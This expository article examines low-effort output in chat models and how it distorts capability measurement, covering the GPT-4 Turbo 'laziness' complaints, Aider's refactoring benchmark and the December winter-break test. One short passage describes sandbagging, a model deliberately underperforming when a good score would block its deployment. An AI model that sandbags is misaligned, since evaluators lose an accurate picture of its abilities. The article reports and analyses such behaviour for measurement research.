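# Low effort in chat model outputs, and what it means for measuring capability

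## Low effort, ability and benchmark scores

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer written requests with text or computer code, sometimes deliver less than the user asked for and less than they can produce. Suppose a user asks for a complete program, about 200 lines long, that reads bank statements and sorts the spending into categories. The model returns 40 lines, with the opening, one finished function, and the comment "add the remaining functions here". When the user rewords the request to ask for every function in full, the model returns all 200 lines, and the program works.

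The comment in the 40-line reply is a placeholder, a comment or phrase that stands where requested content should be. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy*, a page from the makers of the programming tool Aider, gives two typical examples: "…add logic here…" and "…include original method body…". The reply is an example of low effort, meaning output that falls short of the request although the same model produces the missing part under slightly different conditions. Nobody could have known this from the 40 lines alone, because a model unable to write the remaining functions might have returned the same text.

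A test's conditions are everything about it except the questions and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds and are fixed once training ends. Conditions include the wording of the prompt, the answer format, the date, the length limit and the settings. A model's capability is what it can do under the best conditions a fair tester could supply. Elicitation means finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out that capability. The user who reworded the request was doing elicitation on a small scale.

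### What counts as a capability

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the way that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) restates the distinction without presupposing human-like knowledge. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance can understate competence, as when an anxious student fails an exam despite knowing the material, or overstate it, as when a student who knows none of the material passes by cheating. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore holds that a single test result, whether a pass or a fail, does not prove that a system has or lacks a capacity.

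*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability by average performance rather than performance under the best conditions. A model has a capability if its expected score across a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. A model that leaves placeholders under nine wordings out of ten may well lack the capability to write complete files by this standard, although it has that capability by the best-conditions standard.

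Whether to measure a model's average or best-case performance depends on the question. Someone picking a tool for daily work needs the average over ordinary prompts, while someone asking whether a short reply is the best the model can do needs the best case. Low effort can only be defined relative to that best case. *The Master Key Hypothesis* also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which require further training.

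### Changing the conditions

The word "fair" in the definition of capability rules out giving the answer away, since almost any model could produce 200 lines if the prompt contained the finished program. The usual test is therefore to change the conditions without supplying any information about the answer. If the missing work then appears, the model already had the ability. A new wording, a higher length limit or a different date in the prompt supplies none of the bank-statement program, but a hint or a correction does give information about the answer. Telling a model that it chose wrongly in a four-option question also gives it information, because it eliminates one option, so a correct second attempt is partly due to the tester's help.

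Replies to the same request vary, so a careful tester repeats the old wording as well as the new one. If the full file had come on a second try at the original request, the ability would be just as certain, but the rewording would not explain the success. The length of the answer also matters, because a model won't produce 160 working lines of code by luck, but a blind guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. A single switch from wrong to right on such a question is therefore very weak evidence.

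The test can also show only that a model is able to do the work, not that it is unable, because the tester may not have found the right conditions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and complains that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.

Testers also differ over how far elicitation should go. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed institutes, asks only for a level of performance relevant to the test's purpose, which need not be the upper bound (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Its guidance also recommends tuning prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another, because a tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may fit them to those particular questions. METR (2024), an organisation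 that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, aims to measure everything a model could do with a plausible amount of enhancement after training, including fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so success after it is weaker evidence about the original model than success after rewording the prompt.

### How a model produces a reply

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words or code, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses its weights and the tokens so far to compute a score for every possible next token. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A 200-token reply takes 200 passes through the weights (Anthropic, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, 2026).

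Sampling means picking the next token at random, in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favours the highest-scoring tokens. The probability of a token with score z is exp(z/T), divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the bank-statement program has reached the point where its next function should begin, and only two tokens are in contention. One starts the function and has a score of 2, and the other starts a comment and has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the function gets a probability of 73 percent and the comment 27. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the split to 88 and 12, and raising it to 2 changes it to 62 and 38. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, which corresponds to a temperature of zero. Even then, the International Network notes, outputs can vary,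 for instance because a provider processes many users' requests in batches.

Each token the model chooses becomes part of the input for the next one. Once the model has written the token that starts a comment, the most likely continuation is the rest of a comment. A modest difference in probability at one point can therefore determine whether a reply is 40 lines long or 200.

The probabilities come from training. A model trained only to continue text from the web and books may respond to a request with more requests, since lists of questions are common in such text. Developers therefore add instruction training, which uses example requests with good replies to make similar replies more probable. People or other models then rate competing replies, and developers adjust the model's weights to favor the kind that rates higher. Both steps can affect how long and complete the model's replies tend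 to be. Programmers often abbreviate code when they explain it to one another, and a rater may prefer a short reply that is easy to check. Placeholders could become probable in this way, though this does not establish their cause in any given model.

The user's message is rarely the whole input. Developers or software can place text called a system prompt before the message, and users usually don't see it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sends the message with a system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier conversation and any files in use. A change in any of these shifts the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, so a user who types the same sentence on two days may be sending different inputs.

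A token limit caps the length of the output. In Anthropic's system, the reply stops mid-stream when it reaches the cap, and any reasoning the model writes before its reply counts toward the same cap. Output limits can be far tighter than input limits. A forum thread, *GPT 3.5 Turbo is Lazy when Generating Code*, reproduces OpenAI's description of one GPT-4 Turbo model that could take in 128,000 tokens and return at most 4,096. A reply that hits the cap tends to break off in the middle of a line or sentence, so it is fairly easy to distinguish from one that finishes properly but contains a placeholder.

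The reasoning effort setting affects how many tokens of intermediate reasoning, or "thinking", a model produces before it answers. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five levels from low to max and describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The model receives the chosen level as an input with the request and has been trained to respond to it. In Claude Code, the setting also affects how many files the model reads and whether it checks its work. Other companies offer similar settings. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* counts roughly five or six levels for each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Mistral's *Adjustable* documents an effort setting for a small Mistral model.

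Many users never change the effort setting, so the default matters. A request that names no level runs at high on Claude Opus 5 and at medium on its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. The setting is distinct from low effort in the output, since a model may return the complete file at its lowest level or leave a placeholder at a high one. Anthropic says that changing the level on Claude Opus 5 does not reliably shorten the visible reply.

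### From a run to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A run is one pass of a model through the benchmark under one set of conditions. Software puts each question into a prompt, sends it to the model and finds the answer in the reply. It marks multiple-choice answers by comparing them with the key, and code by checking whether it passes a set of tests. Another language model often marks essays, using a written grading scheme. The software then combines the marks, most simply as the percentage correct.

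Scoring discards much of the information about why an output failed. If the bank-statement program were a benchmark task, the tests would call functions that the 40-line file does not contain, and the file would get zero. A complete file with a faulty method would also get zero. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a single failed question as "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the answer can also cause a failure.

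How much low effort affects a benchmark score depends on how the benchmark combines marks from repeated attempts. Suppose a model writes the complete, working file on 3 attempts out of 10 and leaves a placeholder on the others. Its average mark is 30 percent. Some benchmarks instead report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the task is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 83 percent for this model with five attempts. The average is closer to what a user gets from a single request, and pass@k is closer to the model's best-case capability.

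An item flip is a test question whose answer changes between correct and incorrect when only the conditions change. Flips can leave the total score unchanged, as when a new prompt turns ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct. Partly for this reason, the International Network asks testers to keep full records of inputs, outputs and settings. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, treats benchmarks as a common measuring instrument that cannot serve every purpose. The wording of a prompt is only one of several sources of error in a score.

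### Cannot, did not, chose not to

A poor answer can mean that the model cannot do the task (inability), that it can but did not (low effort), or that it chose not to (deliberate underperformance).

A failure counts as inability when no fair change of conditions gets the model to do the missing work. METR similarly distinguishes "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, from "spurious" ones, which have an easy fix and little to do with underlying capability. It counts "laziness" as spurious and defines it as doing part of a task and suggesting that someone else finish, or describing the work instead of doing it. Some failures fall between the two. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes, and telling it to hurry would help on that task but hurt on others. METR presents the scheme as informed guesswork that it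 has not confirmed by experiment.

Anthropic gives Claude Code users a rough test for failures: "did it not try hard enough, or did it not know enough?" If the model skipped a file or did not run the tests, Anthropic advises raising the effort level. If it had everything it needed and worked through the problem but still got it wrong, Anthropic advises switching to a larger model.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, means that a model does worse because of what a good result would lead to. UK AISI uses the term for strategic underperformance during evaluations, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) uses it for models' tendency to underrepresent their abilities where that may be in their interests. In one set-up the paper describes, researchers gave a model mathematics questions and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half correctly. A tester can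 observe whether the quality of the answers depends on the stated consequence.

A change of conditions can restore the missing work whether the model was deliberately underperforming or making little effort. The test described above therefore rules out inability but does not distinguish between these two explanations. To tell them apart, the tester needs to keep the task the same and vary the consequences of a good result.

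Users and developers often call this phenomenon laziness. In its description in the forum thread, OpenAI puts the word in quotation marks and applies it to cases where "the model doesn't complete a task". That use is reasonable, because "lazy" here is shorthand for the missing lines and doesn't suggest, as it would of a person, that the model would rather avoid the work.

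## GPT-4 Turbo's unfinished code, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. Developers could call it from their own software as gpt-4-1106-preview, and OpenAI also added it to the paid version of ChatGPT. Programmers' first impressions were good. It scored slightly higher than previous GPT-4 models in early coding benchmarks run by the makers of Aider, and it could take in much longer files.

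### Three-row tables and placeholders

By the last week of November, users were posting examples of unfinished work on X and Reddit. Ettinger's *‘Dawg it won’t listen’* collected several of them. One user described the response to his request for a table as "Here's the first three lines." The app developer Nick Dobos asked for the game Pong in SwiftUI, a toolkit for building apps for Apple devices. He got code with placeholders and to-do notes, even after telling the model to leave them out. Dobos said he would rather have the reply cut off so that he could press the "continue" button, which works only when a reply hits the token limit.

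ChatGPT gave other users instructions instead of doing the work. In *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, Jeffrey described a Reddit user who wanted a data file listing many products but got a single entry as a template to fill in. In *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy*, Griffin (2023) reported replies telling people they were perfectly able to do the job themselves.

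The startup founder Matt Wensing asked ChatGPT to list the weeks between 27 November 2023 and 5 May 2024. It replied that it could not produce an exhaustive list and gave a rough count of 24 weeks (the correct count is 23). When Wensing showed it how the list should look, it wrote the list. A sample of the format supplies almost none of the dates, so the first reply was low effort. Repeating the original request might also have worked.

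In late November, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, compared new ChatGPT sessions with ones from July, when he had used it to analyse data by writing and running code. Digital Trends reported his conclusion that GPT-4 still had the knowledge but now explained how to fix his code when he wanted it to make the fix itself. Mollick called his testing anecdotal.

The posts don't establish how often GPT-4 Turbo left work unfinished, because people post failures more readily than ordinary successes. They also don't show how often the older model had done so. Matsakis (2023) wrote in *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?* that it was unclear how widespread the problem was.

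Many users suspected that the cause was cost-cutting at OpenAI, since long replies take more computing time and the company had just paused new subscriptions for lack of capacity. Matsakis pointed out the same incentive but found no evidence of a deliberate policy. One Reddit user argued that the new model followed instructions more closely than the old one and that people were prompting it badly. Another replied that the model regularly ignored the very detailed instructions in the six or so customised versions of ChatGPT he had built. Mollick thought that an overloaded system or an unannounced change of prompt might be responsible. He noted that ChatGPT's mobile app already used a different prompt, which led to shorter answers.

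### Earlier complaints about GPT-4

People had been saying since the summer that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a study from Stanford and Berkeley seemed to support them. In *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. The average reply shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9 because the June version skipped the steps and gave only its answer. In another test, the share of programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52 percent to 10 percent.

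The March version's long replies contained less work than they appeared to, even though the short replies are the ones that look like low effort. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined the first release of the study. They found that the March version typically listed the possible divisors and then declared the number prime without trying them. It almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Because the first release had tested only primes, this change lowered the score from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent, which looked like a large loss of ability.

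In October, Chen and colleagues revised their paper, using a mix of 500 primes and 500 composites, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 95 points to 33. The March version of the model labelled about 70 percent of the composites correctly, which a model that always guessed "prime" could not do. But more than half of the composites in the range are even, so many needed hardly any checking. When Narayanan and Kapoor removed every composite with a factor below 30, they judged all the model versions equally poor.

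Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar objection to the programming test. The June version tended to put extra text around its code, and the first release of the study counted that as a failure without checking whether the code was correct. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the data showed a loss of capability. Even after the correction, Digital Trends repeated the original figures in November, when complaints about GPT-4 Turbo were spreading, and Nagpaul (2024) repeated them the following February in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*.

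### OpenAI's statements

OpenAI (2023) responded on 8 December through ChatGPT's account on X. It acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier" and wrote, "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". It added that "model behavior can be unpredictable" and that it was looking into a fix.

In a later post, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, OpenAI said that perhaps only some prompts had got worse, and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice such a pattern. In another, quoted by CIO Dive, it wrote that training chat models "is not a clean industrial process" and that two training runs on the same data could produce models that differed noticeably in writing style, how often they refused requests and test results. OpenAI also said that it tested new models before release,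 partly by comparing them with the old ones on real users.

The remark about training runs could explain why GPT-4 Turbo left more work unfinished than its predecessor, but not why a model would get worse while its weights stayed the same. Most of the complaints came after 11 November, however, so users may have been discovering how the new model had behaved from the start rather than noticing a decline.

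In its December post, OpenAI also addressed only "the model". A company can change the system prompt or settings without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI did not say whether it had done so. ChatGPT's system prompt included the current date, so it changed every day anyway, and some users guessed that the model wrote less because it was December.

Will DePue of OpenAI wrote that the company was "working on fixing a recent laziness issue", according to Jeffrey. Matsakis reports that two OpenAI employees publicly blamed a known software bug for at least some of the cases, but the article does not describe the bug. If the bug cut replies short, those cases had little to do with how the model selected words.

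On 25 January 2024, OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo for developers, gpt-4-0125-preview, in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). The company said that this version completed tasks such as writing code "more thoroughly" than the last and was meant to reduce "laziness". By then, more than 70 percent of requests from its GPT-4 developer customers had moved to GPT-4 Turbo. Developers could use the name gpt-4-turbo-preview to get each new preview automatically, but the model behind their software could then change while their own code stayed the same.

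On 4 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy". The January announcement had been about the version for developers, and Altman gave no measurement for either product.

OpenAI never published a cause. CDOTrends' *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo Update Fixes Laziness Problem* noted that the January announcement didn't explain what had gone wrong or what the company had changed. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future* suggested that safeguards against misuse and efforts to cut running costs were partial causes, but offered no evidence for either. OpenAI also gave no figure for how often either version left work unfinished, so its announcement doesn't show whether the update worked.

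### A benchmark built to provoke placeholders

Paul Gauthier published figures on the problem. He develops Aider, a tool that passes a user's request and code files to a model and applies the changes the model returns. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders in only two or three of the 133 small Python exercises in his existing benchmark, mostly the longest ones. He explains in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* that he therefore set out to build a test that would provoke the problem.

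The new test used refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Gauthier wrote a script to search nine popular open-source Python projects for long methods, which are functions that belong to a larger unit called a class. Each method's class had to have at least twice as much code as the method, and the method had to make no use of the object it belonged to, so that a programmer could move it out of the class almost unchanged. The search produced 89 tasks. In each one, the model had to turn a method into a stand-alone function with the same name and update any code that called it.

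A model can do most of this task by copying, since the full text of the method is already in its input. If it leaves out a function body, that is probably not because it couldn't write it. The task is therefore a better test for low effort than a request for a new program, where a model may use a placeholder for code it could not have written.

Gauthier counted nodes in a syntax tree to detect missing code. Python turns a program's text into this tree, in which each node stands for one element, such as a function, a name or a number. The line "return x * 2" becomes six nodes: the return statement, the multiplication, the name x, a note that the program is reading x, the multiplication sign and the number 2. The methods in the benchmark had 100 to 250 nodes or more. Comments do not appear in the tree, so a model that replaces 20 lines of code with a comment leaves a much smaller tree.

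A task passed if the edited file met four conditions:

- Python could still read the file.
- The method now existed as a stand-alone function.
- The new function had about as many nodes as the old method.
- The class was still there and had shrunk by about that number.

The third condition catches most placeholders. A function containing only a comment fails even the first condition, because Python requires at least one real statement. Gauthier calls the procedure a basic sanity check. A function with one wrong variable name would pass, since its node count would be the same.

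Gauthier picked the 89 tasks to be difficult, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders in 12 of them (13 percent) under Aider's original edit format, compared with about 2 percent of the small exercises.

### The same edit in two formats

Gauthier's main experiment changed only the format in which the model had to describe its edits. Suppose the bank-statement program contains a function that labels any payment above 100 as large, and the user wants to raise the threshold to 500. Aider's original format, the search/replace block, gives the old text followed by the new:

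```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    if amount > 100:
=======
    if amount > 500:
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

A unified diff, the format that programmers' version-control software normally uses to display changes, marks each line:

```
@@ ... @@
 def size(amount):
     # flag big payments
-    if amount > 100:
+    if amount > 500:
         return "large"
     return "small"
```

A minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign a line to add and a space a line to keep. Standard diffs also give line numbers, but Gauthier had found that GPT-4 handled these badly, so Aider prompted the model to leave them out. Aider then treated the diff as another search and replace, searching for the lines marked with a space or a minus and replacing them with those marked with a space or a plus. Both formats therefore carried the same instruction, and neither helped the model decide what to change.

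The scores differed greatly:

| Model and measure | Search/replace blocks | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), tasks passed | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), tasks with placeholders | 12 of 89 | 4 of 89 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), tasks passed | 26% | 59% |

The older GPT-4 could not have scored above 72 percent, because it could handle only about 8,000 tokens at a time and 28 percent of the files were too large to fit.

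GPT-4 Turbo failed four in five of these tasks with search/replace blocks but passed three in five with a different format. The difference is far too large to be chance. Since the format gave no hints about the answers, the model was capable of many tasks that it had failed, and a tester who had used only search/replace blocks would have underestimated it.

### Placeholders or failed edits?

Gauthier presented the result as a threefold reduction in laziness, which matches the fall from 12 tasks with placeholders to 4. The score rose from 20 percent of the 89 tasks to 61 percent, or from about 18 tasks to about 54. The model therefore passed about 36 more tasks with unified diffs, but only 8 fewer tasks had placeholders. Even if all 12 of the original placeholder tasks had failed and the 4 later ones had passed, placeholders would account for at most 12 of the 36.

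So at least 24 of the extra passes, and more likely about 28, must have another cause. The obvious candidate is that Aider could apply more of the edits correctly. In a search/replace block, the search text has to match the file, so a model that changes a line while copying it can make the whole edit fail. Moving a method means reproducing it twice, once to delete it from the class and once to write the new function, which gives the model many chances to make a mistake.

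Aider's system prompt asked the model to rewrite whole functions instead of scattered single lines. In Gauthier's other experiments, removing that request raised editing errors by 30 to 50 percent. Aider also automatically repaired many faulty diffs, such as those with missing plus signs or wrong indentation. Switching off these repairs increased errors ninefold on the older set of small exercises. Some of the gain from unified diffs may therefore come from Aider's repair software and not from the model.

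Omissions that Gauthier did not count as placeholders could account for part of the difference. One of his measures of laziness was the number of new comments containing "...", which misses code that the model dropped without a comment or replaced with a comment that has no dots, such as "rest of the method here". The node count would fail such a file, but the published score does not separate those failures from badly applied edits. For omissions to explain the whole gain, about 28 more tasks would need to have had uncounted omissions under the old format than under the new one, more than twice the number of placeholders he found. It's possible, but Gauthier reported that the node count agreed well with the comment count, which would be odd if most omissions left no comment.

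Some failures look like formatting errors but result from the model leaving something out. Gauthier noted that the model sometimes skipped lines it did not intend to change when it copied out the old code. The search text then no longer matches the file, and the edit fails. A breakdown of the failures by condition would have resolved much of the uncertainty about their causes. Files that Python could not read would suggest badly applied edits, and functions with too few nodes would suggest missing code.

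The older June model's results also suggest that unified diffs did more than correct a new habit of GPT-4 Turbo's. On the about 64 of 89 files that fit in its context window, the June model's score rose from roughly 36 percent to 82 percent, a slightly larger gain than GPT-4 Turbo's. If the format had worked mainly by reducing GPT-4 Turbo's laziness, it should have helped the older model much less. Gauthier did not report how many placeholders the June model left, so it may have had more of the same problem than was remembered by the many disappointed users who wanted it back.

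The fall from 12 placeholder tasks to 4 is probably real, but the numbers are small. If the format had no effect on placeholders, a split this uneven would turn up by chance 1 to 8 percent of the time, depending on how many tasks had placeholders under both formats.

Gauthier's explanation for the fall was that diffs are usually read by programs rather than people, so a model writing one would be less inclined to leave informal notes that the software can't follow. This fits programmers' habit of abbreviating code for each other, which they can't do in a working diff. He did not test the explanation separately. Diffs were also very common in the models' training text, which could have made the edits more accurate regardless of the intended reader.

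He had tried many alternatives, including line-number formats, OpenAI's own structured output, and prompts about being tireless and diligent. Unified diffs beat them all by a wide margin. The best result from many trials is usually partly due to luck, but luck would not account for a 41-point difference.

A later test by Gauthier, which averaged five runs for each score, found smaller effects that varied by model. Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 60.5 percent of coding tasks when it returned its code as ordinary marked-up text and 54.1 percent when it had to wrap the code in JSON, a strict data format. OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 solved 60.0 and 59.6 percent, respectively. Because the same format can affect models differently, a comparison of models in a single format can partly reflect how well the format suits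 each of them.

### Blindness, missing hands and a $2000 tip

Users had meanwhile been sharing their own fixes. One person who replied to OpenAI's December post said he solved the problem by telling ChatGPT that he had no fingers and needed the whole thing written out. Others recommended offering it a tip.

Gauthier combined several of these in one prompt, telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2000 and suffered from a trauma about truncated code. The prompt lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score with both search/replace blocks and unified diffs. Aider's write-up does not give the size of either drop.

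Because the appeals were tested together, the result does not show which of them lowered the score, or whether one might have helped by itself. It also does not show whether the prompt made replies longer. A model could write out every line and still fail the task by getting the edit format wrong, and the score would not reflect the improvement. The practical answer was still clear for Aider users, because they needed edits that worked.

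### Whether the January update worked

Gauthier's benchmark let outsiders check OpenAI's fix, and the reported results were poor. A user on the forum of Cursor, another programming tool, wrote in *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier* that Aider's test had found the January model lazier than the November one, but quoted no scores. Aider's next release supported the new model but kept its GPT-4 Turbo shortcut pointing to the November version, according to NewReleases' *github Aider-AI/aider v0.23.0*. That is consistent with a poor result, though a careful developer might have waited to switch anyway.

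The next version, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, could also take images as input. It scored 34 percent on the refactoring tasks, according to Best of AI's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding*, a summary of Gauthier's findings. The summary calls it the laziest coder of all the GPT-4 Turbo models. The model scored 62 percent on Aider's general code-editing benchmark, below every earlier GPT-4 model. Gauthier kept the November version as Aider's default.

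If the test used unified diffs again, a score of 34 percent means the model passed about 24 fewer tasks than the November model. But the label "laziest" is based on the same score that combined missing code with badly applied edits in the first experiment. A model that was worse at writing diffs would also have scored lower, and the drop on the general benchmark, where placeholders had been rare, suggests that omissions were not the only cause. The tasks were not too hard for models of the time. Best of AI reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus led the refactoring ranking in May 2024 with 72.3 percent.

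The January update may still have helped in ordinary conversations, which Gauthier did not test and for which OpenAI released no numbers. The outside evidence suggests that the update did not help with edits to large code files, and that OpenAI's next version did worse on them than the model users had complained about.

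## Whether the date in the prompt changes the work

Some users suspected that the date in ChatGPT's system prompt was making the model write less. One user, replying to OpenAI's statement of 8 December 2023, wondered whether language models "get seasonal depression", reasoning that the model imitates people and about 90 percent of people live in the northern hemisphere. Another user, Mike Swoopskee, suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year (Science Times, 2023). This idea became known as the winter break hypothesis.

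The hypothesis requires that people write shorter or less complete text in December, that enough of this text carries its date, and that the model applies the pattern to any request with a December date. Matei Zaharia, who co-wrote the study of GPT-4's changing behaviour, told CIO Dive that December text might be less detailed than May text. But programmers on holiday often post nothing, which would make December texts in the training data fewer but not necessarily shorter. Users were also already complaining about GPT-4 Turbo in November, which is hard to explain by a December date.

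### Rob Lynch's test

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the hypothesis on GPT-4 Turbo through OpenAI's API. He repeatedly requested the same machine-learning program, written without libraries, under two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December. He collected 477 replies under each. In his post of 11 December, which Willison reproduced, Lynch reported a mean length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. A t-test comparing the two means gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

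Lynch's post gave no unit for the lengths. Saleem reported them as tokens in *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy*, but they cannot be tokens, because the May average would have exceeded GPT-4 Turbo's limit of 4,096 output tokens.

The lengths were almost certainly in characters, the unit given in *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a summary by the technology team at Ximalaya, a Chinese audio company. The test's cost, reported in the summary as about $28, supports this. Lynch's 954 replies totaled about 4 million characters, or roughly 1 million tokens at four characters per token. At the price of $30 per million output tokens in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview*, they would have cost about $30. If the lengths had been in tokens, the cost would have been about $120.

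The December replies were 212 characters shorter on average, a drop of 5 percent, or perhaps half a dozen lines of code. Lynch did not report whether any of the programs were incomplete. Briefer comments or tidier code could account for the difference, so his result does not establish low effort even for this one request. A 5 percent cut also would not produce the placeholders that users had complained about.

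### What the p-value implies

The t statistic is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, which is how much that difference would typically vary if the experiment were repeated. With n replies per month and a standard deviation of s characters, the standard error is s × √(2/n). A p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ with 477 replies per month corresponds to a t of about 5.2. Multiplying t by √(2/477) gives the standardised difference, which is the difference as a fraction of s, as about 0.34. Dividing the difference in characters by 0.34 gives an s of about 630 characters.

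A difference of 0.34 is modest. If reply lengths are roughly normally distributed, a random May reply would be longer than a random December reply about 59 percent of the time, which users would be unlikely to notice in daily use.

The difference is nonetheless too consistent to come from chance in the sampling of replies. If the month had no effect on this request, a gap this large would appear less than once in four million experiments. Zaharia told CIO Dive that the effect was so small it "could well just be due to chance". That is hard to reconcile with Lynch's p-value, unless Zaharia meant chance in the choice of request.

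### Ian Arawjo's failure to reproduce it

Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, was lead author on *ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a tool for comparing prompts. On 12 December he wrote on X, in a post that Science Times embedded, that he still could not reproduce Lynch's finding "at N=240". He added that the lengths of the replies did not follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), according to a Shapiro-Wilk test. He concluded that a t-test could not compare the averages and that ChatGPT had no seasonal disorder.

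The objection to the t-test matters little with samples this large. The test requires the averages to be approximately normal, and averages of several hundred replies usually are, even when the individual lengths are not. The main danger is that a few enormous values dominate the average, and the token limit ruled those out. Skewed lengths do little harm because the skew largely cancels when two groups of equal size have similarly shaped distributions. With hundreds of replies, the Shapiro-Wilk test can also detect departures from normality too small to matter. The p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ may be somewhat off, since the approximation is poorest for very small probabilities, but a correction would not bring it near 0.05.

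Arawjo's own data are a better reason for doubt. Van der Watt (2023) reports in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Arawjo also ran a test suited to non-normal data and found no significant difference. How much this counts against Lynch depends on whether Arawjo had 240 replies per month or 240 in total, which is unclear from his post.

The chance of detecting a real difference depends on the expected t value, which is the standardised difference multiplied by √(n/2), where n is the number of replies per month. If the true difference is 0.34, 240 replies per month give an expected t of about 3.7. Arawjo would then have passed the significance threshold of roughly 1.96 about 96 percent of the time, so his failure would be a 1-in-25 event. With 120 replies per month, the expected t is 2.6 and the chance of passing is about 74 percent, so his failure would be a 1-in-4 event,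 which is hardly surprising.

Ximalaya's summary describes an attempt by an unnamed ChainForge user with 80 replies for each month and a p-value of about 0.089. If that user was Arawjo and he counted replies the same way both times, his larger attempt had 240 per month, but neither assumption is certain. The smaller attempt had only a 56 percent chance of detecting Lynch's difference. Its p-value corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.27, close to Lynch's, although the summary omits which month had the longer replies.

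The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lynch's data are compatible with a true difference of about 0.21 to 0.46. If it was 0.25, Lynch's estimate was a little high, and a test with 240 replies per month would miss the effect about one time in five. The newsletter Superhuman mentioned that another X user, thebes, claimed to have reproduced Lynch's result, but it gave no figures.

### Why one request is not enough

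Even a perfect replication would have shown only that GPT-4 Turbo wrote slightly less for one request when the system prompt contained "December" instead of "May". The winter break hypothesis is about requests in general, and Lynch tested only one. More replies to that request would give a more precise estimate of their average length but no information about other requests.

Suppose that changing the month typically shifts the average reply length for a request by about 200 characters, up for half of requests and down for the other half. The month then has no overall effect. But a tester who collected 477 replies per month for just one request would usually find a highly significant difference, and about half of these testers would conclude that the model works harder in December.

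Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, call this kind of mistake the fixed-effect fallacy. They gave GPT-4 simple tasks with definite answers, such as counting the items in a list or multiplying two numbers, and ran enough trials to detect small differences. Seemingly trivial changes to the wording or inputs shifted its accuracy by far more than sampling could explain, so a result for one wording does not reliably predict the result for another.

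Lynch compared only two months, which is a weakness because any two words in a system prompt might produce slightly different average lengths. A fair test would use many different requests and all twelve months, and would count missing functions as well as characters. If December stood out across the requests and neighbouring months did not, that would be evidence of a seasonal pattern.

### Six models under nine dates

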